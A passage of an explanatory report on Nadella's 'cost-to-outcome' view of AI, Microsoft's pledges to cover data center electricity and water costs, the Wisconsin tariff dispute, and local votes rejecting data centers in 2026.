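Nadella took up that problem in "The Two Frontiers of Intelligence", an essay he posted on LinkedIn on 6 December 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Satya Nadella's two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* that the first frontier is building intelligence and the second is building with it. On the first, Nadella welcomed the debate about how fast AI companies should develop more powerful models. Most of the essay concerns the second, which he calls the "cost-to-outcome frontier".

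He argues that today's models are capable enough for much everyday office work, so a company should ask "how much intelligence the task is worth". He borrows the idea from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1961 that each extra search for information brings a smaller return. Just as a shopper who has compared five prices gains little from checking a sixth, a company gains little by using its most powerful model to decide which department should receive an email.

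One of Nadella's examples is the "decision engine", a small program that picks from a fixed set of options in milliseconds. Microsoft and its customers use these programs to decide whether a task needs a large model.

A simple calculation shows why this can save money, and when it can't. The average cost of finishing a task is the price of the AI's attempt, plus the chance that it fails times the cost of having a person fix it. Suppose an attempt costs 1 cent with a small model and 20 cents with a large one, and a repair costs $5. On an easy task, where the small model succeeds 99 percent of the time and the large one 99.5 percent, the small model costs 6 cents per finished task and the large one about 23 cents. On a hard task, where the small model succeeds half the time and the large one 95 percent, the small model costs $2.51 and the large one 45 cents.

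The price of tokens matters much less if a person has to check every answer. Two minutes of checking at £20 an hour costs about 67 pence, several times the price of either attempt. The Government Digital Service concluded that Copilot needed human oversight at all times. For such work, an employer would save more by making the output easier to check than by finding a cheaper model.

Cost per outcome is a better measure than the one Nadella emphasized at Davos, tokens per dollar per watt, because it counts finished work. Using it should also reduce the electricity each task takes, since small models generally need less. But it makes his explanation for the slow gains harder to defend over time. If the models are already good enough for much office work, a lack of better ones can't explain why some companies still see no improvement. Either their managers have not yet redesigned the work, as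 Nadella believes, or many of the tasks Copilot speeds up never held the organization back.

The customer also decides what counts as an outcome. A company might count every complaint it answers, whether or not the person who complained is satisfied. Its cost per outcome includes only what it pays for AI and labor, not any increase in household electricity bills that its use of AI helps cause.

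## Electricity: Microsoft's promise to pay for its data centers

On 13 January 2026, a week before Nadella spoke at Davos, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced a plan for the American communities where the company builds data centers. Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) makes five commitments. The first, about household electricity bills, begins "We'll pay our way".

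Microsoft called it "both unfair and politically unrealistic" to ask the public to help pay for AI's electricity, especially when tech companies are so profitable. It acknowledged that some people think the public should help because AI will be so beneficial.

### The five commitments

| Commitment | What Microsoft says it will do | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | Ask utilities and regulators to charge it enough to cover the full cost of serving its data centers, and pay for the grid upgrades they need | State regulators and, for interstate transmission, federal ones |
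| Water | Improve water-use intensity by 40 percent by 2030, return more water to each district than it takes, and publish its use by region | Anyone can read the figures, but Microsoft compiles them |
| Jobs | Train local people to build and run data centers, with unions and colleges | Hard to check, because Microsoft set no number |
| Local taxes | Never ask a town to lower its property tax rate | Local tax offices |
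| Training and charity | Offer free AI training through schools, libraries and business groups, and support local nonprofits | The organizations that are supposed to receive it |

Microsoft doesn't set its own electricity rates, so its commitment on prices is partly a promise to ask to be charged high rates. The promise becomes enforceable only when a regulator writes it into the rates or Microsoft signs a contract with the utility. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Vows Its Data Centers Won’t Boost Consumer Power Costs* (2026) noted on the day of the announcement that it was unclear how the company would achieve its goals.

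The tax commitment is easy to test, but it covers only local property taxes and does not mention the sales tax exemptions that many states give data centers. Microsoft's best example is Quincy, a farming town in Washington State where it has built more than 20 data centers since 2008. County property tax revenue tripled over two decades, and the share of Quincy's residents in poverty fell from 29.4 to 13.1 percent between 2013 and 2023. Poverty also fell nationally in those years, and other companies have data centers in Quincy, so Microsoft can't take credit for all of the improvement.

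All five commitments apply to data centers that Microsoft builds, owns and operates. Microsoft also rents space in other companies' data centers, and S&P Global (2026) reports that this is a growing part of its strategy. Microsoft's own data centers used only about 43 percent of the company's electricity in its 2025 fiscal year, though offices used some of the rest. The January plan doesn't clearly protect the neighbors of a data center that Microsoft leases.

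### How much electricity and water

The world's data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, and household bills are measured in kilowatt-hours. The agency now expects data centers to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, according to Kitson (2026) in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. Its earlier projection, in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, was 950 terawatt-hours, or about 3 percent of the world's electricity.

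The same analysis supports the point that more efficient AI need not use less electricity in total. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centers used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Ordinary chatbot questions are a small part of this. The IEA estimates that if every conventional internet search became a simple AI query, those queries would use under 4 terawatt-hours a year. Making videos and running agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request.

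Microsoft used 37.0 terawatt-hours of electricity in the year to June 2025, according to its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026). That is 24 percent more than the year before and twice as much as in 2022. Revenue grew more slowly, so the company used 131 megawatt-hours (131,000 kilowatt-hours) per million dollars of revenue, up from 75 megawatt-hours in 2020. The largest site, in Boydton, Virginia, used 3.1 terawatt-hours, an average of about 355 megawatts.

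Microsoft's water use follows the same pattern. Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026) reported that water efficiency in the company's data centers had improved 25 percent since 2022, which puts the 40 percent goal within reach. But the effect on a town's reservoir depends on total withdrawals, and Microsoft's rose 53 percent between 2022 and 2025, to 13.3 billion liters, half of it from areas short of water.

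When Microsoft promised to return more water than it takes, it was still far from that goal. Of the 11 American locations in the fact sheet, only Phoenix and San Antonio got back more than Microsoft withdrew in the year to June 2025. Quincy got back 833 million of the 1,292 million liters withdrawn. Boydton had received nothing yet, though Microsoft expects projects there to deliver water by 2030. Microsoft published the location figures for the first time in July 2026, as Changemakr's *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap* noted, so outsiders can now follow its progress. The accounting firm Deloitte reviewed the company-wide totals for the latest year but not the location figures.

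None of the five commitments concerns greenhouse gases. Microsoft's emissions rose 25 percent in the same year, from 16.2 million to 20.3 million tons, by the company's preferred method of counting. Part of the increase came from a decision to stop relying on certain renewable energy certificates, which had lowered its earlier reported totals. But emissions from the electricity Microsoft used also rose 21 percent on a measure that ignores such certificates and counts only the mix of power plants on each local grid. Paullin (2026), in *Microsoft’s Clean Energy Reversal Collides With Virginia’s Climate Goals*, accused the company of backpedaling on a key climate promise while data centers boomed in Virginia.

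### How a data center can raise a household's bill

An American electric utility usually has a local monopoly, and a state regulator decides what it may charge. When the utility builds a power line or power plant, the regulator lets it recover the cost from customers over many years, plus a profit on the money invested. The regulator also decides how to divide the cost among households, shops and factories. If a utility builds a line for a data center and the regulator divides the cost in the usual way, households pay part of it.

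Take an illustrative case in which a data center needs $500 million of grid upgrades, and the utility recovers the money in equal payments over 20 years at 8 percent. The annual payment is about $51 million:

500 × 0.08 ÷ (1 − 1.08⁻²⁰) ≈ 51

If a million households split that cost equally, each would pay $51 a year. The regulator can instead assign the whole payment to the data center under a large-load tariff, a separate set of charges for very large electricity users, so that households pay nothing for the upgrades.

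They are safe only while the data center keeps paying. If it closed after five years, about $436 million would still be owed. Klaus and MacCarthy (2025), in *Boom or bust*, worry about this outcome if AI demand turns out to be a bubble. One of their remedies is to make data centers pay more of the cost at the start.

Utilities may not push hard for such protections. In CleanLaw's *Who Will Pay for Data Centers’ Massive Power Bills?*, Ari Peskoe and Eliza Martin of Harvard Law School point out that utilities profit by building infrastructure, so data centers are attractive customers. According to Floodlight's *Power for data centers could come at ‘staggering’ cost to consumers*, Peskoe and Martin also found that some utilities appear to have hidden how much other customers pay to fund special deals. They cite a lawsuit alleging that Duke Energy concealed a $325 million discount for one large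 customer and planned to shift the cost to everyone else.

Bills can also rise through the wholesale market, where many utilities buy electricity from power plants. When demand grows faster than supply, the price rises for all buyers. If data centers use up the spare supply and push the price from $40 to $44 per megawatt-hour, a household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year pays $40 more, even if the data centers have paid for every wire and transformer they needed. A large-load tariff that covers only grid upgrades does not address this increase.

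### Whether bills have risen

The strongest evidence of higher bills comes from PJM, which runs the grid and the wholesale market across much of the Mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest. Kury (2026), in *It may be almost impossible to make data centers pay*, cites a report in which the organization that monitors this market concluded that expected demand from data centers was a primary reason for $23 billion in price increases, which customers will be paying until at least the end of 2028. PJM pays power plants in advance to be available, based on forecasts of demand, so data centers can raise customers' bills before construction is finished.

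Cathy Kunkel, an analyst quoted by Romer (2026) for NPR, thinks it is "almost inevitable" under current rules that ordinary people will subsidize "the wealthiest industry in the world". Bills may also keep rising. *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026) cites a projection that growing demand will add $14 to $37 a month, adjusted for inflation, to household bills in Virginia by 2040. This projection is only a rough guide because the range is wide and 2040 is 14 years away.

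But a data center can also lower its neighbors' bills. The IEA compares this to a busy airline route, where reliable passenger numbers let the airline charge less per seat. Much of a utility's cost is fixed, because it has to pay for its lines and plants however much electricity it sells. Suppose those costs are $2 billion a year and the utility sells 20 billion kilowatt-hours, or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours. The fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls to about 9.5 cents if the data center needs $100 million a year of new equipment, but rises to about 10.5 cents if it needs $300 million. The break-even point is $200 million, because the new equipment then also costs 10 cents for each kilowatt-hour the data center buys.

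A data center, then, may well reduce bills where a region has power to spare, but it will probably raise them where supply is tight. The IEA warns that the second case is common because data centers are large, arrive quickly and tend to need new plants and lines. In its plan, Microsoft attributes recent increases partly to inflation, supply shortages and overdue grid repairs. Those causes are real, but they clearly don't explain all of the increase in PJM.

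Working out what one company owes is much harder. A new power line may serve a data center, a growing suburb and a wind farm, and there is no single correct way to split its cost. In October, Neuman (2026) reported for NPR in *AI data centers* that it was still difficult to determine how much households pay for data centers or gain from them.

### The tariff in Wisconsin

Microsoft is building a large data center campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and named the state as a model in its January plan. In 2025, the local utility, We Energies, had proposed an electricity tariff for "Very Large Customers". Microsoft's vice president of energy, Bobby Hollis, told Wisconsin Public Radio that the draft would "ensure we are protecting other ratepayers".

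The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin thought the draft tariff needed stronger protections, and on 24 April 2026 it approved the tariff with major changes (*PSC Overhauls We Energies’ Data Center Tariff*, 2026). It rejected We Energies' proposal that customers other than data centers pay part of the cost of new power plants the company classed as "capacity-only". The commission's chair, Summer Strand, said the idea "opened the door to a lot of risk", according to WisBusiness' *Regulators reject proposal to have ratepayers share data center power plant costs*.

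The commission also set a minimum term of 15 years and lowered the threshold for the tariff from 500 megawatts to 100, according to Insight on Business' *WE Energies rate request for data centers OK’d*. Clean Wisconsin, an environmental group that took part in the case, says the tariff is now mandatory above that size. We Energies expects data centers to cover $5 billion of the cost of new power plants in 2027 and 2028, WPR reported.

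So Microsoft had endorsed a draft that the regulator found too generous to companies like Microsoft. Microsoft supported the principle and may have expected the commission to improve the draft. But its promise to pay "our way" leaves room for argument about how much it should pay, and in this case the commission set a higher figure than the draft had.

We Energies overstated the approved plan's protections when it said the plan "ensures that no costs to serve data centers" will fall on other customers. The commission has limited power over transmission, the high-voltage lines that carry electricity over long distances. The American Transmission Company (ATC), which owns the lines in that part of the state, expects to spend more than $500 million connecting Mount Pleasant. Wisconsin Watch explained that only the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can change the rules that spread such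 costs over all of ATC's customers.

As a partial fix, the state commission required data centers to pay a minimum transmission charge based on the electricity they say they will need. One commissioner called it a "temporary stopgap measure", according to Wisconsin Watch's *Wisconsin regulators send ATC back to the drawing board*. In August, ATC and We Energies asked FERC to approve a similar 15-year agreement for Mount Pleasant. In the illustrative case above, with payments spread over 20 years, about $203 million would still be owed when a 15-year agreement ended.

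Microsoft objected in a filing on 21 August, telling FERC that the agreement had no mechanism to stop We Energies' other customers from paying for the new lines. It also complained that the two utilities, which are affiliated, had negotiated the deal without Microsoft. The Citizens Utility Board, which represents customers, protested the same day. It expected ATC's standard charges to fall short of what data centers cost the grid, though it thought the proposal was better than the existing arrangement.

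This is the best evidence that Microsoft takes its promise seriously, since it was asking a regulator to close a gap that might have left other people paying its costs. Microsoft also had its own money at stake. According to Utility Dive, it complained that it could end up paying twice and that the fee for leaving early would give ATC a windfall. Microsoft asked FERC to send the dispute to a settlement judge, or else to reject the agreement.

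### Other pledges

Microsoft adapted its commitments for Canada in April, in *Building AI infrastructure the Community-First way in Canada* (2026). In June it proposed a similar tariff in Nevada, according to Wilden (2026) in *Microsoft seeks Nevada tariff to shield ratepayers from data center costs*. Under the proposal, large customers would pay for equipment that a utility builds specifically for them and keep paying the standard charges for the wider grid.

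Its rivals made a similar promise within two months. On 4 March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to "build, bring, or buy" enough new power generation for their data centers and to pay for the grid connections. TechInformed reported that they also agreed to pay the rates they negotiate whether or not they use the electricity. This protects other customers if a data center stands half empty.

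In the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026), presidential adviser David Sacks described this as a pledge that new data centers "would not increase electricity prices" for households. But the pledge is voluntary, and Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* calls it non-regulatory. The pledge goes further than Microsoft's January plan in one respect, because a company that adds as much supply as it uses should put less pressure on wholesale prices.

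Governments can protect other customers in ways a company's pledge can't. Oregon has a law to protect smaller customers from the cost of powering data centers. In June, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told the country's grid operators that their rules for connecting large users might be inadequate. FERC (2026) described "a host of urgent challenges" in serving those users while keeping electricity reliable and affordable, and asked the operators how they would prevent costs from shifting to other customers.

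### What money doesn't cover

Critics have focused on the years before new power plants open. Abe Silverman, an energy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, asked in OPB's *As electricity costs rise* (2026) what regulators can do when tech companies "can simply outbid grandma for power in the short run". Some consumer advocates want the companies' fair share to include the price increases their demand causes for electricity, natural gas and grid equipment. Microsoft has promised to cover the cost of serving its own data centers, which is a smaller sum.

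Microsoft's best answer is to add supply. The company says it has contracted for 7.9 gigawatts of new generation in the wholesale market that covers much of the Midwest, more than double what it consumes there. That should help relieve the shortage, but only once the new plants are running. If many of them are wind or solar farms, their average output will also be well below their rated capacity.

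Data centers can also use less power when supply is tight. The Wisconsin proposal allowed We Energies to cut power to very large customers when the grid was under stress, as a Microsoft spokesperson pointed out to WPR. That would give households first claim on electricity during a shortage, which Microsoft's payments alone would not.

Paying fairly and being useful are separate grounds for public consent. A data center could meet Microsoft's January commitments while producing nothing but spam, and running a hospital's software would not excuse it for raising the neighbors' bills. Most industries only have to pay their costs. A casino, for example, can buy electricity without showing that it improves education outcomes. If AI companies covered every cost they caused, the public would have less reason to demand the proof of usefulness that Nadella expects.

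Scarcity weakens this argument. While new plants are under construction, a company's money can't produce more electricity and mostly determines who gets the existing supply. Households pay higher prices, and the extra revenue goes to the owners of power plants. People then have good reason to ask what the electricity is for, as they did about the water used by the pulp mill that shared a scarce supply. Fair payment can make that question less pressing, but it probably can't remove it until supply catches up.

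It is also hard for the public to see whether Microsoft is paying its fair share. We Energies has applied for higher rates in 2027 and 2028. If a family in Mount Pleasant gets a larger bill, the bill won't show whether the nearby data center contributed to the increase.

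## Refusals: towns and voters who turned data centers down

In October 2025, three months before it promised to cover its own costs, Microsoft gave up a data center site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, because of local opposition. Caledonia is a village of about 25,000 people. In January 2026, neighboring Mount Pleasant approved 15 more Microsoft data centers. The company, the county and the technology were the same, and We Energies would probably have supplied both sites. AI was no more useful in one village than in the other, so something else must explain the different results.

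### Caledonia and Mount Pleasant

In mid-July 2025, Valerie Lancelle noticed small roadside signs in Caledonia about a proposed rezoning. According to Media Milwaukee's *Residents in Opposition*, she looked up the agenda for the next planning meeting and learned that an unnamed company wanted to build a data center on about 244 acres of farmland and countryside. She called Prescott Balch, who had recently retired after 38 years in the technology industry. Lancelle started a petition and went door to door, while Balch researched data centers.

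Residents knew the plan only as "Project Nova" until 23 September, when Microsoft confirmed that the project was its own. FOX6's *Microsoft reveals Caledonia data center plans; residents raise concerns* described strong opposition from dozens of people at a packed meeting. At a later village plan commission hearing, 39 of the 49 speakers were opposed, and Media Milwaukee noted that eight of the nine in favor represented an organization with a stake in the project. The commission approved the rezoning 5 to 2. Nine days later, before the village board could make the final decision, Microsoft withdrew, citing "the community feedback we heard", according to TMJ4's *Microsoft pulls plug on plans for 244-acre data center in Caledonia*.

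Lancelle and Balch both suspected that Microsoft was no longer sure how the board would vote. If they were right, Caledonia's residents won the same way the pulp mills' neighbors did, by putting pressure on people who had the legal power they lacked.

They objected mostly on local grounds. "We're against development on that plot of land," Lancelle said. Balch described the fields as a buffer against noise and unsightly buildings, and thought Microsoft wanted the land because it was across the street from a power plant. That location would save the company tens of millions of dollars on transmission lines, in Balch's view. Lancelle also doubted the financial benefits, because the projected tax revenue depended on three data centers being built.

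Residents also resented the secrecy, though they blamed the village more than the company. When officials created a zoning category that allowed data centers, they didn't mention that a project was waiting for it. Balch thought it "entirely normal" for Microsoft to withhold its name for a while, but he said the board's conduct had made residents skeptical of everything it told them.

Mount Pleasant had its own land dispute years earlier. In 2017 the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn promised to invest $9 billion there and employ 13,000 people. Rural residents gave up their properties, but Foxconn never built the huge factory. The village had also created a tax incremental district, in which property taxes from new development first pay for the roads and utilities that serve it.

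In 2023 Microsoft agreed to buy more than 1,000 acres of the Foxconn land for $100 million. The company received no public financial incentives and guaranteed that the property would be assessed at $1.4 billion or more by 2028. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that the deal might let the village pay off the district's debts 7 to 14 years early. Once the debts are paid off, Microsoft's latest projects should produce more than $75 million a year in property taxes for the village, the county, schools and other local bodies, according to Civic Media (2026).

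The village board unanimously approved the 15 additional data centers in January 2026. Microsoft already owned the land, which was zoned for industrial use, according to FOX6's *Microsoft data centers; Mount Pleasant approves expansion plan*. Six residents spoke in favor and three raised concerns, according to a CNBC report cited in w.media's *Microsoft gains approval for 15 new data centers in Wisconsin*.

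The Foxconn episode seems to have helped Microsoft in Mount Pleasant and hurt it in Caledonia. Mount Pleasant had debts and an empty site, and its board president, Dave DeGroot, said in 2023 that people were "thrilled" to get Microsoft "irrespective of the jobs". Some of the people who would have minded most about the farmland had probably already moved away. In Caledonia, Foxconn's broken promises made residents wary of the next big project, according to Milwaukee Magazine's *Sparks Fly As Big Data Centers Come to Small-Town Wisconsin*.

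We can't tell from two villages which difference between them mattered most, but it can't have been Microsoft's promise to pay its way, because Mount Pleasant had accepted the company more than two years before the promise. The promise may have made the January approval easier. FOX6's *Mount Pleasant advances Microsoft expansion project with little opposition* quoted one person who cited it as a reason to think Microsoft was honest.

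### The votes of 3 November 2026

A year after Microsoft left Caledonia, data centers were on the ballot in 10 states. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 local measures. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, reports that voters chose to limit or oppose data centers in 40 of them. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, reports that Redbud Consulting's separate tracker listed 45 measures, also with only one exception.

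The measures ranged from requests for voters' opinions to permanent bans. These four give an idea of the variety:

| Place | What the measure does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| North Berwick, Maine | Permanently bans data center development | 78% for |
| Janesville, Wisconsin | Requires a public vote on any plan worth more than $450 million for the former General Motors site | 63% for |
| Joliet, Illinois | Asks, without binding the city council, whether it should approve AI data centers | Nearly 80% against |
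| Harwood, North Dakota | Would have added reviews and a public hearing before the city could approve a large industrial project | 76% against |

Janesville's measure was a response to a proposed $8 billion, 11-building campus that would have needed 800 megawatts, according to Ballotpedia News. The proposal had already failed by November, but residents wanted a say over future proposals. Cathy Erdman, who campaigned for the measure, told Schulz that it would make the city's decisions "more accountable to the citizens" (*Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave*, 2026). Business groups replied that the site already needs $30 million of environmental cleanup, and that the risk of losing a referendum would send investors elsewhere.

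Janesville suggests that Mount Pleasant's experience may be hard to repeat elsewhere. Both places had a large industrial site in need of a new use, yet Janesville's voters still wanted the power to refuse a data center.

Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five Ohio communities that approved outright bans and four that banned only data centers using more than 25 megawatts. In Trenton, a residents' group collected the signatures to put a similar 25-megawatt limit on the ballot (Costello and Nissley, 2026, *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*). A 25-megawatt limit allows a small data center but rules out one like Microsoft's site in Boydton, Virginia, which averages about 355 megawatts.

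The Illinois votes are not binding, but they come closer to measuring opinion because the question was simply whether people wanted data centers. Besides Joliet, four townships voted against data centers, each with 74 to 83 percent of the vote, according to reports collected by Miller (2026) in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*. The measures in Joliet and Janesville neither banned data centers nor halted all planned ones, so Mother Jones, which Miller quotes, overstated the results when it wrote that voters everywhere but Harwood had done one or the other.

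### Why Harwood differed

Harwood, a town of fewer than a thousand people, rejected its measure by 325 votes to 105. The measure would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project. It would not have banned data centers, though news outlets described its defeat in headlines as a vote in favor of them. It also would not have affected the 280-megawatt data center that the developer Applied Digital was already building in Harwood.

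Mayor Blake Hankey opposed the measure because it also covered other businesses and "would have been financially burdensome to a city our size". Greenwood suggests that Harwood's voters may have voted the opposite way because they faced a different choice from voters considering a ban.

Supporters of the measure blamed the campaign against it. *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026) reports that the regional chamber of commerce and a coalition of residents paid for mailers urging a no vote. Michael Swartz, who championed the measure, said a rewritten summary on the ballot made it sound more burdensome. He said he would probably have voted no himself if he had seen only the summary.

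Harwood's project began with at least as much secrecy as Caledonia's. The mayor signed a nondisclosure agreement with Applied Digital in July 2025, and Swartz told Rogelberg that residents learned of the data center about three weeks before construction began. Applied Digital replied that it holds many more public meetings than the law requires. The secrecy made some residents angry enough to organize, but too few to win the vote. By then the data center was already under construction, and the measure could affect only future projects.

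If Harwood's vote was not really an endorsement of data centers, then the industry's defeat in Janesville was not really a rejection of them either. A clearer test will come on 15 December, when the city of Mandan, North Dakota, is due to vote on banning data centers that need 25 megawatts or more (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

The 40 defeats in 41 votes also make refusal look more widespread than it is, because opponents petitioned for many of these votes and a town that is content with its data center has no reason to hold one. The large majorities are better evidence of hostility than the number of defeats.

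### Moratoriums and blocked petitions

Some towns have chosen a moratorium, a temporary legal ban on approving or building data centers. The Maine Monitor's *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections* reports that seven towns besides North Berwick approved 180-day bans in November. *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (Baustin, 2026) reports that early results in June pointed to an easy win in Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, for a permanent ban that would be California's first. Statewide limits may be popular too. Trapnell cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71 percent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centers.

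Courts have stopped some opponents of data centers from forcing a vote. In Frederick County, Maryland, opponents sought a referendum on a 2,615-acre zone for data centers. They needed 15,611 signatures and submitted 21,029 valid ones, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. But the state's highest court upheld a ruling that blocked the referendum (Key, 2026, *Maryland Supreme Court Upholds Decision Blocking Frederick County Data Center Referendum*). A judge in Independence, Missouri, likewise ruled that residents could not force a vote on tax incentives for a data center.

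Voters who can't reject a data center may still be able to vote out the officials who approved it. In June, local politicians in some Maryland counties lost their seats in primary elections because of frustration over data centers, according to observers cited in WTOP News' *Data center frustrations cause upheaval in Maryland county primaries* (2026).

In April, two-thirds of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, demanded a say over future tax districts costing $10 million or more, but the vote came too late to stop construction of a $15 billion data center campus for OpenAI and Oracle. The mayor, Ted Neitzke, who told Milwaukee Magazine that "you either ripen or you rot as a community," had supported the campus because he saw adding housing as the town's only other way to grow.

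### How much construction the opposition has stopped

Data Center Watch estimated that local opposition blocked $18 billion of American data center projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Microsoft scraps plans for Caledonia data center site*, which cites the estimate, notes that an AI company funds the group. That company has an interest in how serious the opposition looks, though it isn't obvious whether a high or low estimate would benefit it.

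A few enormous projects can dominate a total measured by value. More than two-thirds of the $64 billion comes from projects that opponents had only delayed, and a developer may build a blocked project somewhere else. But the period ends before Microsoft left Caledonia and before any of the 2026 votes, so the total is probably much higher by now.

Opponents have blocked particular sites, but the industry is still growing quickly. The $18 billion of blocked projects is about a tenth of what Microsoft alone expects to spend on capital investment in 2026, although a project's value can cover several years of spending. Virginia had 439 data centers in operation or under construction and another 501 announced, according to figures from the industry tracker Aterio in Milwaukee Magazine's January 2026 issue.

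### What people object to

Fortune (2025) cited a September 2025 poll in which 44 percent of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby. In Wisconsin a month later, the Marquette Law School Poll found that 55 percent of residents thought the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits. Republicans, Democrats and independents disapproved about equally.

Those polls show how many people are opposed but not why. The reasons that reporters and campaigners give vary from place to place:

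- **Bills and pollution.** Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the November results to anger over both. Electricity bills are the objection closest to Nadella's warning about scarce energy.
- **Water.** Port Washington's officials said their campus would use 20,000 gallons a day. Clean Wisconsin put the figure at 54 million by including the water needed to generate the electricity, so the two sides were measuring different things.
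- **Noise.** Swartz worried about an elementary school within about a mile of the Harwood site.
- **Land.** This came first for Lancelle and Balch in Caledonia, where speakers also complained of "industrial creep".
- **Secrecy.** Stephanie Justice, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Schulz that voters were "tired of being cut out" and of learning about data centers long after officials did. Her group campaigns for transparency, so one would expect it to stress this reason.

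Dislike of AI itself is harder to measure. Ben Green, who studies data centers at the University of Michigan, told Milwaukee Magazine that most people have no clear way to influence AI, but they can speak to a local zoning board. On this view, people can also use a hearing about farmland to voice fears about AI's effects on jobs or public debate. Miller cites a national poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote, but that result doesn't separate views on AI from views on data centers.

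Doubts about whether AI is useful hardly appear in these accounts. Opponents may still have such doubts but talk about noise instead, because they have good reason to use arguments that work at a zoning hearing. Balch found that facts and data persuaded officials better than emotion did.

A survey experiment could help separate these motives. Researchers could describe the same proposed data center to everyone, but tell a random half that it will run hospital software and the other half that it will generate advertising videos. They could also randomly vary whether it raises local bills and whether the developer consulted residents. If the building's purpose changed people's answers about as much as the bills did, Nadella's emphasis on usefulness would look justified.

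### Lost permission or ordinary land-use disputes

There is a good case that these are ordinary fights over land. People object to large buildings near their homes whatever happens inside them, and Lancelle said her group was not against development elsewhere in the village. Janesville's and Harwood's measures also covered other kinds of development. Residents can vote against a data center and still use AI, and the ballot results are no evidence that people have stopped using it.

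A dispute over one plot of land doesn't explain a permanent ban on every data center in town, or why voters as far apart as Maine, Ohio and California approved such bans within a few months. The Ohio measures that set a limit in megawatts also base the ban on how much electricity a data center uses, and electricity is the resource Nadella was talking about. Megawatts may just be a convenient measure of size, but the limit still restricts how much power one data center can use.

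Both descriptions are partly right. Voters in these towns have withdrawn the permission developers need to build near them, but not permission for AI as a whole. They also seem to have acted mainly for reasons other than the one Nadella gave.

Caledonia shows this most clearly, because Microsoft argued there that data centers are useful. In its *Village of Caledonia datacenter project overview* (2025), Microsoft told residents that local businesses, government, hospitals and schools rely on data centers every day. That is true, and Balch, after 38 years in the industry, knew it better than most, but he opposed the site anyway. His case is evidence that usefulness is not enough, although Microsoft was defending data centers in general rather than AI. The case doesn't show whether usefulness is necessary.

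Statewide bans would come closer than local refusals to the loss of social permission Nadella warned about, since a developer could no longer go to the next village. Maine may be the first state to try one. Governor Janet Mills vetoed a statewide moratorium earlier in 2026, but her elected successor, Hannah Pingree, has said she would sign a ban. Their party will also have larger majorities in the new legislature.

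## Jobs, corporate power and safety: what else consent may depend on

The towns that turned down data centers mostly did so for reasons Nadella hadn't mentioned at Davos. In June 2026 he added other reasons, telling The Wall Street Journal that the public would not put up with an AI industry that promises to eliminate office jobs, calls its product a possible weapon and keeps the gains for a few companies. These objections could apply even if the industry's products worked extremely well.

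### The June interview

In a Journal interview with Bradley Olson and Tina Li, reproduced in Infinity Compliance's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella*, Nadella complained about how the leading AI companies sound to everybody else. He said they can't announce that "all white-collar jobs are gone", add that AI "could even be a weapon", and then expect to "use all the power to build data centers". He named no companies, but the Journal read this as criticism of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that AI could wipe out half of entry-level jobs by 2029. OpenAI's Sam Altman had also predicted heavy job losses, though he had recently said he was "delighted" to have been wrong.

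Nadella also said people would not tolerate a few companies "doing all of the learning for the world". The Next Web's *Microsoft’s Nadella turns on the AI giants he helped build* reports that he compared the likely backlash to the anger that followed globalization, when whole communities lost out despite assurances from politicians and businesses that they would not. He told executives who see AI as a way to cut staff to reorganize jobs instead, but admitted this would still involve "a lot of displacement". He said better publicity would not be enough: "We now have to do the hard work in earning the social permission."

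He had made a similar argument earlier that month at a live recording of Hard Fork, the New York Times technology podcast. According to the transcript *Satya Nadella on Microsoft's OpenAI Deal, Xbox's Reset and the A.I. Economy* (2026), he said an economy driven by AI "can't be about three firms", and that impressive models in an economy growing at 2 percent were "not going to end well". His benchmark for truly general AI is 10 percent growth. When the hosts asked how the industry could become more popular, he cited the benefits data centers had brought to Quincy, Washington.

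Nadella's remarks about jobs expose a problem with his four January tests. AI can lose permission by being useful if what helps some people harms others. Software that does the work of ten clerks is useful to their employer and makes it more competitive, which satisfies one of the tests. But the clerks may lose their jobs, and Nadella now says the industry will lose its permission if that happens.

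### Token capital

Nadella proposed a remedy in an essay he posted on X on 14 June, which had more than 65 million views by the time SmarterX published *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Says Your AI Edge Is Humans Plus AI*. The essay opens with "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable", where "frontier" means the most capable AI models. Nadella argues that if a few of these models absorb what every company knows, the companies will end up with nothing of their own to sell.

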